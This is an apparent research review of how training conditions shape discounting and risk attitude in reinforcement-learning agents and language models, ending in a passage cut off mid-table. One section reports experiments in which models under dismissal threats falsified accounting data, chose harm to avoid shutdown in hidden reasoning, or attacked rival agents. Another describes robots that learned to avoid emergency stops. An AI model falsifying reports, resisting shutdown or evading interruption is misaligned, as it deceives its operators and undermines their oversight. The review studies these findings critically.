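Harhen and Bornstein (2023) simulated how early-life unpredictability affects expectations about time. Over 1,000 trials, their agents learned that a cue predicts a reward, which followed in 75% of trials and came at step 30 on average. The reward nearly always came close to step 30 for one group of agents, while its timing varied widely for the other. To represent adulthood, the researchers then froze what the agents had learned and moved the agents to a stable environment where the reward came at step 50 or not at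 all.

The agents with an unpredictable past now reacted more strongly to a missing reward than to one that arrived, while the other agents did the reverse. This is because agents used to irregular timing had learned that a reward could come late, so they still expected that one might come at step 50. A reward then was less of a surprise to them, and a missing one fell further short of what they expected. Agents used to regular timing no longer expected a reward by step 50, so one that arrived was better than they expected.

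If such agents continued to learn, stronger reactions to missing rewards would lower their expectations. As with unequal learning rates, this would tend to make them pessimistic and cautious about gambles. But the agents in the simulation made no choices, so the simulation is not evidence of impatience or of any attitude to risk. The carry-over is also an assumption, because Harhen and Bornstein prevented any further learning.

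The result also depends on the new timing. During the first phase, when rewards still came around step 30, agents with irregular timing showed the opposite pattern. They reacted less to missing rewards than the other group did, and more to rewards that arrived. Moving to a stable environment therefore produces the bias towards bad news only if the reward also comes later than the agents with a regular past expect.

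Scarcity also changed the outcome. When only 25% of early trials brought a reward, even the agents with irregular timing reacted more to rewards than to their absence. At 55% they showed no bias, and at 75% and 95% they reacted more to missing rewards. An agent has to expect a reward to be surprised by its absence. The effects of scarcity and unpredictability therefore didn't add together, as they would if hardship had a single effect. The strongest bias came from an environment that was unpredictable but rich in rewards.

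### Harshness and variability together

Pope-Caldwell, Deffner and colleagues (2024), in *Variability and harshness shape flexible strategy-use*, varied both harshness and change in one experiment on people. They expected changing conditions to make people try alternatives more often, but only if failure did little harm. In an online game, participants filled a tube with water by choosing between four jars. Each time the tube was full, it rained and one forest fire went out. In the stable version, the best jar stayed the best. In the variable version, the contents of the jars changed a lot and unpredictably. Each version also had a harsh form, in which the tube leaked after every choice.

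The main measure was how often people left a jar that had just given them plenty of water. In the variable environment, they did this slightly less often when the tube leaked. The estimated reduction was between −2 and 11 percentage points in the first study (100 adults) and between 0 and 6 in the second (199 adults). In the stable environment, where people rarely left a good jar anyway, the leak made no clear difference.

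Participants in the second study also earned £0.03 each time they filled the tube. In the variable environment, they left good jars less often than participants in the first study, by 0 to 14 percentage points with the leak and 1 to 19 without it. Pope-Caldwell and colleagues count the payment as a form of harshness because it raises the cost of failing. But it is also a chance to gain, which may simply make people more attentive. The second group was also about ten years older on average.

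These effects go against the life-history prediction, since harsher conditions made people stick with what worked. But the effects are small, and fewer than 40% of participants in each study felt more than slightly stressed by the leak. An ideal player may also have had no reason to change strategy, because the best jar stays the same if the leak drains the same amount whichever jar the player chooses and the number of choices is fixed.

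Pope-Caldwell and colleagues distinguish variability, which is how much conditions change, from predictability, which is how regular the changes are, but their experiment manipulated only variability. If the jars had changed on a regular schedule, players could have learned when to switch and would have had less reason to keep sampling. Each person also played all four versions within about 15 minutes, so the results describe how people respond to current conditions, not how a harsh past affects them later.

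## Time preference, risk attitude and pressure in language models

Language models are now the most widely used AI agents. Researchers have often measured their patience and risk attitudes, but have seldom studied how training produced them. A language model first learns to predict text, mostly written by people, in a stage called pre-training. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes imitating good answers and reinforcement learning. The pre-training text contains many examples of people choosing between money now and money later, so a model may give an impatient or cautious answer because people do, regardless of the rewards it received in training.

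### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Researchers measure time preference by offering a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, varying the amounts and the delay. If someone is indifferent between $72 now and $100 in 30 days, their discount rate k on the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt) is about 0.013 per day. If k were 0.005, $100 in 30 days would be worth $87 now.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models discounted future rewards three to eight times less steeply than people. Their discount rate, k, was less than 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, however, one with 4 billion parameters became more biased towards the present and one with 8 billion became more patient.

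*Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and also found the models at the patient end. However, four of the seven had a discount factor above 1, which would mean they value a reward more the longer they wait for it. An agent like that would put off every reward forever, so the models' answers probably didn't come from a stable time preference.

Other studies have had the same problem. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) offered language models choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week. Anyone who discounts consistently needs a larger premium for a longer delay, but the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, accepted a smaller one. The 8-billion-parameter version behaved as expected, but most of the models tested did not, including several that reason before they answer. These were small models,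 so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 some months later. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and such curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. But the main analysis left out models whose choices gave no consistent curve, so we can't infer from it how models in general discount. An agent should also learn to discount hyperbolically if its risk of termination is unknown and varies in certain ways. But people discount hyperbolically too, and GPT-4o learned from their writing, so its curve is not good evidence of such training.

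A simpler test is whether a model can take a deadline into account. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In some prompts the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the smaller sum could come in time. A small Qwen model still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option was listed first. Only leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. A weaker model's choice of the distant reward may therefore not reflect a time preference at all.

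A model's time preference can also depend on the prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. A discount rate measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's choices with another.

### Gambles and certainty equivalents

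Researchers usually test risk attitude by offering a choice between a gamble and each of a series of sure payments. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens, a made-up currency, or a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times and looked for the point where a model switched to the sure amount. A model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but accepts a sure 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. This counts as risk-neutral on their scale because the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average.

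OpenAI's full-size models have moved close to risk neutrality, with certainty equivalents of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Newer models also gave steadier answers when the wording changed. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both trends occur because newer models calculate the expected value and choose the larger number. In support of this, older models came closer to neutrality when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier. Similarly, Tak and colleagues found that with reasoning switched on, small models' choices flipped sharply where the gamble's average equalled the sure payment, but many barely responded to the average with reasoning off.

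Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and its certainty equivalent changed by up to 1.5 tokens depending on how the choices were presented.

Four models also became more risk-averse as the bets grew. When the gamble's average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each applied for risk rose from about 5% of that average to 15%. Claude Sonnet 5's discount rose from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from zero to 8%. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of neutral throughout.

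It also mattered who would receive the tokens. Here are the certainty equivalents for five of the nine models tested.

| Model | Tokens for itself | Tokens for another AI | Tokens for a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

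Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a person. Mikaelson and colleagues then told the models that the tokens would determine something else, such as how much computing power the recipient got. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were towards caution.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reached a different result with investment portfolios. A typical choice was between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. All twelve models were risk-averse. One likely reason for the difference is that each model had to answer immediately with a single letter, so it could not write out a calculation first. The portfolio question also has no correct answer to compute, because it does not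 specify how much return should make up for a given amount of risk. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

Choices between lotteries may also be a poor guide to a model's behaviour elsewhere. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough to analyse. The models chose between lotteries, answered questionnaires about how likely they would be to do things like skydiving, and gave advice on real dilemmas people had written about, such as changing career. Questionnaire answers predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery choices did not. The pattern held loosely for five models released later.

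A question about skydiving can reveal more about a language model's attitude to risk than a question about money. Fish and colleagues explain that models often treat a small lottery as a maths problem, so models with quite different tendencies give the same answer. The models' answers differed much only when the stakes were $1,000 or more, and even then they did not predict the models' advice on questions like the skydiving one. An experiment that looked for carry-over from training with small gambles alone could therefore find nothing even if training had changed how the model advises people.

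### What training does to risk attitude

Comparing a model before and after post-training gives some idea of what post-training does. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six open models pairs of gambles to choose between. They fitted many utility functions, which assign a value to each payoff, to the choices, then checked how well the best function predicted further choices.

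| Model | Further training | Choices predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | To follow instructions | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | To reason at length | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | To follow instructions | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | On mathematics | 74% |

No utility function described the DeepSeek model's choices much better than guessing, which would give 50%. Wang and colleagues classify the model as aligned by reinforcement learning from human feedback. But DeepSeek made it by training a Llama model on the answers of a stronger reasoning model, so its results are weak evidence of how reinforcement learning affects risk attitude.

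Instruction training had little effect on the average level of risk taking. On a standard questionnaire for investors, where a higher score means more tolerance of risk, it lowered Llama's score from 27.8 to 25.6 and Qwen's from 26.9 to 22.7. All four scores count as average. Instruction training had a larger effect on how strongly the models responded to instructions about risk. Without it, Qwen scored 38 when told to be aggressive and 18 when told to be cautious. With it, the scores were 45 and 16. Post-training of this kind seems to make risk attitude easier to change through the prompt.

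Different companies' models still differ consistently in their risk attitudes. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models and 100 people steer a drone through wind, judge how urgently patients needed care, and invest in a changing market. The models and people also rated how dangerous each situation was. Sun and colleagues could therefore compare the models' choices at the same level of perceived danger, so that a model that failed to notice a danger would not look bold.

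Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the tasks only because they left Grok 4 out after seeing its results. With all six models included, the ranking in the drone task had no statistically significant relation to the other two. The models also covered a much narrower range than the people did. The models presumably differed because they were trained differently, but the study can't show which part of the training was responsible.

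Training a model directly on a chosen risk attitude works. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to several levels of risk aversion, and its portfolio choices closely matched those levels. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an attitude extends to new situations. They study this for safety reasons, since a misaligned AI that dislikes risk might accept a modest payment for cooperating, whereas a risk-neutral one might gamble on seizing far more.

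Their target was an agent that values an amount x at

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

with x in dollars. For a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, the average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684. The certainty equivalent is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38, so the agent should take a sure $40 over the gamble. It should still prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5, because the aim was a particular degree of caution and not a refusal to gamble.

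The researchers described this character in plain-language statements such as "I am risk-averse" and put the description in the prompt of one copy of a model. They then trained a second copy, without the description, to respond as the first would. They used 960 open-ended situations for the training and left out menus of numbered gambles so they could use them as a test.

The attitude transferred, but unevenly:

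- On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the target choice in 90% and 95% of cases when the format changed, for example when the decision was part of a larger task. Versions trained directly on menus of gambles managed 46% to 57%.
- On two Gemma models, from Google, direct training on menus did as well or better in the changed formats.
- The Gemma models also became more risk-averse about computing time, and to a lesser extent about lives saved and another person's money.
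- The larger Gemma model was too cautious in every gamble close to the point of indifference.

Dhoot and colleagues also found that the training increased all four models' preference for immediate reward in a separate set of questions, although nobody had trained for this. Impatience here went with risk aversion, as in Tannira and Bettencourt's model of growing rewards, rather than with risk taking, as in popular accounts of life history. The cause is unknown, but the description's praise for modest, reliable payment may have suggested a character who also likes to be paid soon.

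### Why pass/fail scoring rewards guessing

Ordinary training and testing may also affect risk attitude without anyone intending it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that language models state falsehoods confidently partly because most tests reward guessing. Under pass/fail scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability p of being right expects p points from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should always answer, however unsure it is.

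If a wrong answer instead costs c points, answering is worth

p − c(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, only if it is more than 75% sure.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model knows the answers to 60 and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

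| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Any | 68 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 36 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −28 | 60 |

Under pass/fail scoring, guessing earns the model 8 points but also produces 32 wrong answers. Training that rewards this score should teach the model to guess.

A risk-neutral model would also guess here, so guessing isn't risk-seeking in the strict sense. It resembles limited liability, because the model faces no penalty for a wrong answer while the person who relies on it may lose a lot. The habit counts as carry-over if the model keeps guessing for users who would much prefer no answer to a wrong one, such as someone asking about a medicine's dose.

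Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, so that a model can adjust its threshold for answering to each situation. They base their argument about the effect of scoring on an analysis of incentives. They did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare how often each version guessed in other settings.

### Scarcity and shutdown in the prompt

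Several experiments have put a language model under pressure by describing a threat to it. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had four models each manage a company's accounts in a simulation. The prompt included a warning that the model would be dismissed if the company made consecutive losses. The company then made a profit for two years and a loss for three.

All four models reported the profits correctly. They invented a profit in 35% of reports for the first loss-making year, 50% for the second and 70% for the third, averaged over five runs of each model. In many of these cases they also overwrote the original data. The threat of dismissal probably contributed, but comparing good and bad years can't isolate its effect, because a model might also falsify bad results to please its employer. Isolating it would require loss-making years without the threat.

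Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 scenarios in which they could either accept shutdown or save themselves by harming others. Each model had to state two thoughts, a "superficial" one for users to see and an "inner" one that would stay hidden, and make a choice in each.

| Model | Harmful choice in the visible thought | Harmful choice in the hidden thought | Refused to choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
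| GPT-5-Chat | 1% | 93% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 3% | 68% | 18% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 26% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude-Opus-4.1 | 2% | 3% | 32% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 25% | 1% | 0% |

Lu and colleagues take the hidden thought as a sign of what guides a model's behaviour. But asking for a public thought and a secret one also encourages the model to write a character with something to hide. The last row also fits their interpretation poorly, because that Qwen model was far less harmful in its hidden thought than in its public one. Both rates may depend more on the prompt's wording than on any stable wish to survive.

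In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested how agents respond to scarcity in a simulated world where they use up energy and die when it runs out. In one experiment, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. The percentages are consistent with only six trials per condition, so they are rough.

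In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always fetched it when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when the path led through deadly poison. GPT-4.1 and two other models went through the poison every time. So the threat of death made GPT-4o aggressive in the earlier experiment and cautious in this one. Both responses help an agent survive, so "risk-seeking" is a poor description of either.

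Role-play could explain much of this. Models learn from text that contains many stories about desperate people and about machines that resist being switched off, and a prompt about scarcity or dismissal resembles the opening of such a story. GPT-4o attacked less often when the prompt mentioned a game, even with the same energy at stake, which shows that the attack rate depends on how the situation is described. In a clearer example from Tak and colleagues, a Qwen model told to feel fear almost stopped gambling, while one told to feel anger took more gambles, even unfavourable ones. The model's reasoning was calm in tone and treated the emotion as a premise to act on.

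However, role-played behaviour can still do harm. If a model falsifies accounts because a desperate character would, the accounts are still false. Whether the behaviour comes from role-play or a fixed goal matters mainly for prediction, because a change of wording should alter role-played behaviour more easily.

These experiments test how a model responds to its present situation. The threatened and unthreatened runs used the same model with the same training history, and the scarcity existed only in the prompt. They are like studies of animals that are hungry now, while the life-history prediction is about animals that grew up hungry. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether harsh training makes a model impatient or risk-seeking. The same is true of the coin game that Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave to five language models.

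### Whether anyone has tested harsh training

The closest experiment on training conditions is in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained language models on maths problems with different discount factors (γ). Without discounting, a correct answer earned the same reward whatever its length. With γ below 1, each extra token (a word or part of a word) reduced the reward. If γ were 0.9995, for example, a correct answer would earn 61% of the full reward after 1,000 tokens and 37% after 2,000. Lower values of γ reliably made answers shorter but could also make them less accurate. Answers also became shorter on sets of maths problems that the models had not trained on.

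Cutting answers off at random should also teach a model to be brief, because a constant chance of being cut off acts like a lower discount factor (γ). But a model that writes short proofs won't necessarily prefer $50 today to $100 next month. The study measured the length and accuracy of solutions and did not test choices between payments like these.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) measures patience more directly, by having models decide minute by minute whether to keep waiting for a reward. It varies the persona a model adopts and its budget for using tools during the test, not during training.

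As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the risk of termination, the token budget or the volatility of rewards while training a language model and then tested its patience or risk attitude on unrelated choices. Dhoot and colleagues show that training can change both traits, but they trained the models on a description of the attitude they wanted, so their result doesn't show whether harsh or unpredictable conditions would produce such a change by themselves.

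## Designing and testing training environments

A designer can influence an agent's patience and attitude to risk without changing the discount factor γ, by choosing how episodes end, what information the agent receives and how difficult its tasks are. Each of these choices requires more data or computing time, or has side effects.

### Time limits and true endings

Designers usually stop a training episode after a fixed number of steps and restart the agent somewhere else, so that it sees more of the world. A simulated robot that falls over at step 300 loses the rewards it could have earned later, but one still walking when the simulation stops at step 1,000 does not. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that training programs commonly treat the two cases alike, and show that this can make agents short-sighted.

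The difference lies in one term of the value update. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, the agent shifts its estimate for s towards a target:

- r, if the episode truly ended
- r + γV(s′) in every other case, including a time limit

A program that uses the first target at a time limit counts all later reward as zero. Pardo and colleagues tested the effect in a gridworld with goals worth 50 and 20 points in opposite corners. The agent lost 1 point per move, γ was 0.99, and each episode started in a random cell and lasted at most three steps.

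A cell next to the large goal is worth −1 + 50 = 49 points. The cell behind it should be worth −1 + 0.99 × 49 = 47.5. But one visit in three falls on the last step of an episode, where the faulty update uses a target of −1. The estimate settles at the average:

2/3 × (−1 + 0.99 × 49) + 1/3 × (−1) = 31.3

The faulty update therefore multiplies the next cell's value by 0.66 instead of 0.99 at each step. This is the same as adding a one-in-three hazard, and it cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 3. Here is the effect on an agent one step from the small goal and five steps from the large one.

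| How the program treats the time limit | Value of going to the small goal | Value of going to the large goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a true ending | 19 | 6.9 |
| As an interruption | 19 | 43.1 |

In the experiment, the agent with the faulty update always headed for the nearest goal, and the agent with the correct one headed for the large goal. The environment contained no dangers, but a researcher who looked only at the agents' choices could easily blame it for behavior caused by a mistake in the code.

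The correction also works in larger tasks. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements, particularly for two simulated robots that often reached the time limit. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a standard interface between agents and environments that now has separate signals for the two kinds of ending. In its racing car example, the agent should plan for an exact number of laps if the race ends after them, but drive as if the race will continue if only the simulation stops. Many environments restart automatically, so *Jaxnasium* (2026) also saves the last observation of each episode, which the agent needs to estimate what would have come next.

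The correction relies on the agent's estimate of V(s′), which may be poor for states it has rarely visited. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets episodes run past their nominal end until the ignored rewards are too small to matter. With a γ of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the ignored rewards can total up to 100, and bringing that below 1 takes 459 extra steps. For a nominal episode of only 200 steps, this more than triples the number of steps to run.

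Treating an interruption as a true ending can also teach an agent to avoid being interrupted. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes robots that an expert could halt with an emergency stop. When the training program marked these stops as true endings, the robots learned to put avoiding them ahead of everything else, and their success rate collapsed. This happened even though the reward added for this stage of training was always zero. As before, the remedy was to mark the stops as interruptions. The robots could influence when a stop occurred, so losing the value of what would have come after it taught them to avoid stops, whereas the agent in the gridworld could only hurry.

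Developers of language models face the same choice when an answer reaches the maximum length. Penalising such answers can punish sound reasoning for being long, and *DAPO* (2025) found that leaving them out of the update made training more stable and the model more accurate. A tight limit can also bias training towards easy problems. In *DLER* (2025), all 16 attempts at many problems scored zero, mostly because they were too long, so the model learned mainly from problems it could already solve briefly. *DLER* addressed this by discarding problems on which all attempts failed or all succeeded.

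But leaving out unfinished answers is not always best. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that penalising them made the model use fewer tokens and did not stop it from improving in later stages. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), leaving them out helped with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, made almost no difference at 24,000 and did harm at 32,000, probably because an answer still unfinished under a generous limit is more likely to be rambling than sound. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which good answers routinely hit the limit. Leaving them out removed most of the data, and learning stalled until the limit was raised. A designer should penalise long answers if the same limit will apply when the model is used, and otherwise raise the limit as far as the computing budget allows.

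### Showing the agent its time, budget and hazard

Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in what the agent observes if the time limit is part of the task. They illustrate this with a car in a queue, nine places from its exit. Waiting has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a crash, which ends the episode. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the exit.

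With nine steps left, a car that always waits has a 0.2% chance of reaching the exit, while one that always overtakes has a 13% chance. With a hundred steps left, always waiting is almost certain to succeed, while always overtaking succeeds only about 35% of the time. An agent that could see the time left learned to adapt to it, while agents that couldn't see it learned fixed mixtures of the two actions that varied with the random start of training.

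The same applies to a survival budget and to the hazard, since an agent that can't observe them has to learn one compromise for all conditions. But observing a quantity helps only if it varied during training, and the lifetimes of Lange and Sprekeler's agents did not. Designers should therefore vary lifetimes, budgets and hazards over a range that includes the mild conditions they expect in use.

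Showing the agent its remaining time, remaining budget or current hazard level lengthens training, because the agent has to learn good behaviour for every reading. It can also produce odd behaviour at the end of an episode. Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have led to a fall if the simulation had continued. An agent that can see its budget is nearly empty may likewise learn to gamble, and larger penalties won't deter it if the training code ignores losses beyond the budget. The readings must also be accurate after deployment, because an agent that has learned to rely on a hazard gauge will wait in a dangerous place if the gauge wrongly shows zero.

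### Choosing the difficulty

Designers often generate training environments automatically. The simplest method, domain randomisation, draws them at random, but randomly placed walls rarely form a maze. Another method trains an adversary to build environments in which the agent gets as little reward as possible. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) explain in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that this tends to fail because the surest way to keep the reward low is to make the task impossible, for example by walling off the goal.

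One proposal is that the adversary that chooses the training environments should maximise regret, which is the difference between the best achievable reward and what the agent earns. The best achievable reward is usually unknown, so the reward of a second agent trained in the same environments is used instead. In this invented example, the adversary can choose between three mazes.

| Maze | Agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Regret |
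| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open room | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Winding path | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises reward chooses the walled-off goal, from which the agent learns nothing, while one that maximises regret chooses the winding path. If faster solutions earn more reward, the regret-maximising adversary should prefer the easiest task that the agent fails but the second agent solves, so the difficulty rises as the agent improves.

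Dennis and colleagues tested the agents in mazes designed by people. Agents trained with the regret-based method solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a reward-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained on random layouts. In a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. In another experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a hopping robot. Once the researchers removed the limits on the adversary's strength, the reward-minimising version drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

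In the harshest possible environment, where the task is impossible, an agent can't learn patience or recklessness if every policy earns the same reward. But if each step reduces the reward, the agent learns to end the episode as soon as possible.

The weak point of this approach is estimating regret, since calculating it exactly requires the value of the best policy (*TRACED*, 2025). In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found that two common estimates favour mazes the agent already solves often. They instead used an estimate based on how much worse things went than the agent expected, and scored any maze the agent had never solved as zero. This worked much better in mazes where the agent sometimes needed a key. A generator that built each maze while the agent explored it did better still, but training took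 about four times as long. The zero score excludes impossible mazes, but also solvable ones the agent has not yet solved.

A simpler measure is learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. It is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time, 0.09 at a success rate of 90% and 0.01 at 1%. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted learnability because earlier work had found that common regret estimates track it poorly. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, proved under simplifying assumptions that the strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). They rewarded a language model for generating tasks that another model solved about half the time, which raised the second model's scores by up to 40.3 percentage points on five benchmarks. However, learnability did poorly in Mead and colleagues' key mazes, perhaps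 because it depends only on the final result.

Noise can distort both measures. Suppose a task pays 1 or 0 by a coin flip, whatever the agent does. Its success rate is 50%, so its learnability is the highest possible, even though there is nothing to learn. Its true regret is zero, but Dennis and colleagues estimated regret as the second agent's best attempt minus the first agent's average, which would usually give 0.5 here. Designers of noisy environments should therefore compare averages over many attempts.

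Some designers keep the reward-minimising adversary and rule out impossible tasks with separate checks. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write both the environments and the policies as code, and hand-written checks test whether each maze has a solution. This avoids estimating regret, but someone has to write suitable checks for every new kind of task.

The choice of training environments also affects what agents carry over to new ones. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in the top-left corner. When too few mazes had the cheese elsewhere, the mouse learned to go to the corner and ignore the cheese. With random sampling, about 10% of the training mazes had to distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one for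 agents to learn it in two of the three environments tested, and about 1% in the third. Fewer were needed when mazes were chosen by regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's own, because a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in those mazes. But when the best achievable reward was hard to estimate, random sampling could do better.

Impatience could arise in the same way. If the nearest reward is nearly always the best choice, an agent that always takes it loses very little, so training may never correct the habit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest mixing in some episodes, perhaps a tenth of the total, where waiting earns more reward, or using regret to find such episodes.

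### When harsh training is useful

Harsh training makes sense if the agent will face the same hazards in use. A robot that can break should learn in a simulation where it can break, and a short effective horizon is correct if the danger is real and unavoidable. If the danger is avoidable, the training hazard should depend on the agent's actions. Milosevic and colleagues calculate the probability of continuing as

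α = e^(−λc)

where c is the amount by which the robot exceeds its limits and λ sets the severity. With a γ of 0.99, a robot that keeps exceeding a limit by 0.1 has an effective horizon of about 50 steps if λ is 0.1 and about 10 if λ is 1. It recovers the full 100 steps by staying within the limit, so the harshness applies only to the behaviour the designer wants to prevent.

Problems arise when training is harsher than the conditions in which the agent is used. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) comes close to testing this. The researchers trained agents in two gridworlds, one about driving a taxi and the other about walking beside a cliff. During training, the environment replaced the agent's actions with random ones at a rate of 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. The researchers then tested the agents without these replacements.

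To calculate their measure, the "rational risk gap", they add up how much value the agent loses over an episode by not taking the best action at each step. The gap is the difference between this total in the test and its average in training. It grew with the rate of disturbance. At a rate of 10%, randomising the environment further reduced the gap, as did several standard ways of keeping a network simple. For example, a penalty on large weights reduced it from 207 to 150 beside the cliff and from 35 to 15 in the taxi world, although the taxi results varied a lot between the five runs.

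The study shows that training under disturbance can still affect an agent in a calm world, but not how. The gap measures a difference in either direction, so a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that the agent did worse in the test. It also doesn't distinguish between haste, caution and incompetence. For example, an agent that still keeps far from the cliff once it no longer slips loses value through excessive caution, the opposite of risk-seeking. Recording the agents' routes would help to tell these cases apart.

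### Measuring patience in trained agents

Biologists often measure patience by how long an animal stays in a patch of food that is running out. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) did the same with artificial agents, which moved around a simulated field with two patches. After n steps in a patch, an agent received a reward of e^(−0.01n)/30 per step, and entering one patch restored the other. As in the planet game, an agent that doesn't discount future rewards does best to leave once the current reward falls below the environment's average. Discounting makes it better to stay longer, because the journey delays the larger rewards of the fresh patch.

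The researchers trained three agents at each of four values of γ and varied the distance between the patches. On average, the agents stayed in a patch for 122 steps and travelled for 58 steps between patches. They stayed about 10 steps longer for each extra metre between patches, as the theory predicts. On average, they left 15.8 steps later than would be best without discounting, but only 0.9 steps later than was best given their own γ, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Some errors cancelled out in this average, because the agents stayed too long when the patches were close together and left too early when they were furthest apart.

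Apart from those errors, the discount factor the designers set (γ) explained the agents' apparent impatience. Training included no hazard, so the study can't show whether a harsh environment would have made the agents more impatient. But researchers can also use its method in reverse, to infer an agent's effective discount factor from when it leaves. The table shows the best leaving time for a 58-step journey, calculated from the same reward formula.

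| Effective discount factor | Best time to leave the patch |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 91 steps |
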